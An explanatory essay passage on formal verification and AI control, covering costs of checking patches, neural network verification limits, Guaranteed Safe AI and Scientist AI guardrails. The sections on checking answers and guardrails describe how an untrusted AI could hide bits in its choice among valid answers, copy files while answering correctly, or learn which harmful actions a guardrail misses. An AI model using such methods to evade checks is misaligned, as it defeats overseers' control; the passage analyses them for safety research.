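Suppose a company could verify a program that writes software patches for $5 million, and each patch then cost $2.50. The break-even point depends on how the company would otherwise check patches from an untrusted model, using the costs from the earlier patch example:

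| Checking method | Cost per accepted patch | Patches needed to break even |
|---|---|---|
| A programmer reviews every patch | $502.50 | 10,000 |
| An AI reviewer filters them first | $147.50 | About 34,500 |
| A computer does the whole check | $2.55 | 100 million |

Verifying the reasoner saves effort soonest when a person would otherwise have to check each answer. But people often check answers by hand because nobody has written an exact specification, which verifying the reasoner would also require.

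Updates can also wipe out the saving. If the company updated its program after every 5,000 patches and each update required a new $5 million proof, a patch would cost $1,002.50.

### Why this is hard for AI models

Nobody can yet give a realistic figure for F for a large AI model. CompCert's proofs follow reasons its designers already had for believing that each pass works. A neural network's behavior comes from millions or billions of numbers, called parameters, that training has adjusted and that nobody chose for reasons a proof could spell out.

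Verification tools can still prove that a neural network's output has some property for every input in a given range. For example, they may show that a network will recognize a particular picture of a stop sign even if every pixel gets up to 1% brighter or darker.

For example, a tiny network might take an input x between 0 and 1 and have two neurons, a and b, that both compute max(0, x). Its output is a − b + 0.6, which is always 0.6 because a and b are always equal. A simple tool that tracks only ranges calculates that a and b are each between 0 and 1, so it puts the output between −0.4 and 1.6 and can't prove that it is positive. If the tool treats x from 0 to 0.5 and x from 0.5 to 1 separately, it finds that the output is at least 0.1 in both cases, which proves that the output is positive.

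Better tools also track how neurons depend on one another, but they may still have to split the problem many times. Halving the range of each of 1,000 inputs gives 2^1000 cases. Guy Katz and colleagues showed in 2017 that deciding whether some input breaks such a property is NP-complete for networks built from neurons like these. As with unsatisfiable formulas, there may be no short certificate that the property holds. The team's main test case was experimental networks for avoiding aircraft collisions, each with 300 such neurons.

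Tools have since handled much larger networks. In 2022, the benchmarks for VNN-COMP, an annual competition for these tools, included an image classifier with 138 million parameters. Some of the tasks for that classifier let only one pixel change, which makes a large network easier to verify. The 2023 benchmarks included transformers, the type of network behind language models, but these had fewer than 100,000 parameters. Llama 3.1, Meta's 2024 language model, has up to 405 billion.

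Verification has other obstacles besides network size. A proof about small changes to one picture doesn't cover a different picture. There is also no agreed formula for "gives honest advice". And the proofs usually assume exact arithmetic, but computers round numbers. In 2020 Kai Jia and Martin Rinard exploited rounding errors to find inputs that broke properties a tool had supposedly verified.

### Reasoners designed to be readable

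Some researchers have tried to build networks whose reasoning people can read. In 2018 Richard Evans and Edward Grefenstette presented a system that learns logical rules, such as "X is a grandparent of Z if X is a parent of Y and Y is a parent of Z". Their method is called differentiable logic because each possible rule has an adjustable weight, so the system can learn by small corrections, as a neural network does.

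The weights use a lot of memory. When a definition needs two rules, the system gives a weight to every pair of candidates, so 1,000 candidates for each rule require a million weights. Evans and Grefenstette kept this manageable by limiting each rule to two conditions and each relation to two objects.

Neural theorem provers, which Tim Rocktäschel and Sebastian Riedel introduced in 2017, have a similar problem. They can use a fact about a "grandpa" to answer a question about a "grandfather", because they compare words by learned similarity instead of requiring an exact match. But every fact then matches every question to some degree, so the prover can't immediately discard the irrelevant ones. The largest collection in the 2017 experiments had 10,686 facts, so a rule with two conditions could produce more than 100 million combinations. Later versions used only the closest matches and could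 handle around 100,000 facts, still far less than a language model learns from.

The AI systems that now prove major theorems are not readable this way either, but that matters much less when a proof checker can confirm their results.

### What checking each answer leaves out

Checking works only if people can examine the result before it has any effect. An AI agent that deletes a database or sends a confidential email has done the damage before anyone can judge the outcome. A checker can examine the command first, but then it has to predict the command's effects, which is usually harder than checking a finished answer.

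A checker also doesn't control which acceptable answer the generator picks. Suppose a hospital's timetable has to give every nurse enough rest and every ward enough staff. The generator could satisfy both rules and still give the same nurse every night shift. An untrusted generator could also hide messages in its choices. If 1,024 timetables all pass, the choice of one can carry 10 bits of information, because 1,024 = 2^10.

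A correct answer also doesn't show that the generator did nothing else. A program could return the right integral while copying the user's files to a stranger. Running it without network access would prevent this, whether or not anyone checks its answers.

Verifying the reasoner helps with these problems only if the specification covers them. A proof that a timetable program always respects the rest rules would not rule out hidden messages or copied files.

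### Guaranteed Safe AI

In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), David Dalrymple, Joar Skalse and colleagues proposed a way to deal with actions whose effects people can't wait to see. Their approach has three parts:

- a world model, which describes mathematically how the AI system's actions affect the world
- a safety specification, which states which effects are acceptable
- a verifier, which produces a checkable proof that the system meets the specification according to the world model

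For an insulin pump, the world model could be equations for how insulin and food change a patient's blood sugar, and the specification would give its safe range. People could then verify the pump's controller once, or let an untrusted AI model suggest each dose and require a proof that the dose is safe. The UK research agency ARIA set up a £59 million programme, initially under Dalrymple, to develop tools for this approach.

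Andrew Dickson objected in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) that a proof applies to a model of the world, not to the world itself. Nobody has a detailed enough model of a human body or a city, or enough data about its current state. If the insulin equations leave out the effect of a fever, there could be a valid proof that a dangerous dose is safe.

Supporters can reply that a world model may include uncertainty. The equations could allow for a wide range of reactions to insulin, and the proof would then have to cover all of them. But if the range were wide enough to include every illness, there might be no dose the verifier could approve.

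The approach is most convincing where the relevant "world" is a machine that people designed, as in the 2026 proofs about graphics processors. Those proofs use a 2,629-line model of the processor, a specification of what each program should compute, and Lean as the verifier. A model of how people would react to an AI system's advice would be much harder to write and test.

### Scientist AI

In 2025, Yoshua Bengio, a coauthor of the 2024 proposal, and colleagues proposed a different kind of trusted system, called Scientist AI. It would have no goals of its own and would not act in the world. One part would come up with theories to explain data, and another would use those theories to answer questions, with probabilities that reflect how uncertain the theories are. In June 2025 Bengio launched a nonprofit, LawZero, to develop it.

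One proposed use is as a guardrail for AI agents that do act. Before an agent carries out an action, the Scientist AI would estimate the chance of harm and block the action if the chance was too high. Suppose it considers three theories:

| Theory | Probability that the theory is right | Chance of harm if it is |
|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 0.1% |
| B | 9% | 2% |
| C | 1% | 80% |

The overall chance of harm is 0.09% + 0.18% + 0.8% = 1.07%. With a limit of 1%, the guardrail would block the action, even though the action is almost certainly safe under the most likely theory.

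This protection works only if the system has thought of theory C. Bengio and colleagues expect the system's probabilities to become more accurate as it gets more computing power, but that wouldn't prove that a particular trained network has considered every serious danger.

Anyone could also turn a system that only answers questions into an agent by asking it which action would best achieve a goal, carrying out the answer and asking again. The writer Gwern Branwen argued in 2016 that agents would outperform systems that only give advice, so people would have strong economic reasons to build them. AI companies have since built such agents, and Anthropic uses them for some of its alignment research.

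If agents will exist anyway, the guardrail matters more than the ban on acting. But a guardrail is a checker and can make mistakes. If it approves one harmful action in 1,000, and agents propose 10,000 harmful actions, about ten will get through. An agent that learns which actions the guardrail misjudges could get many more past it.
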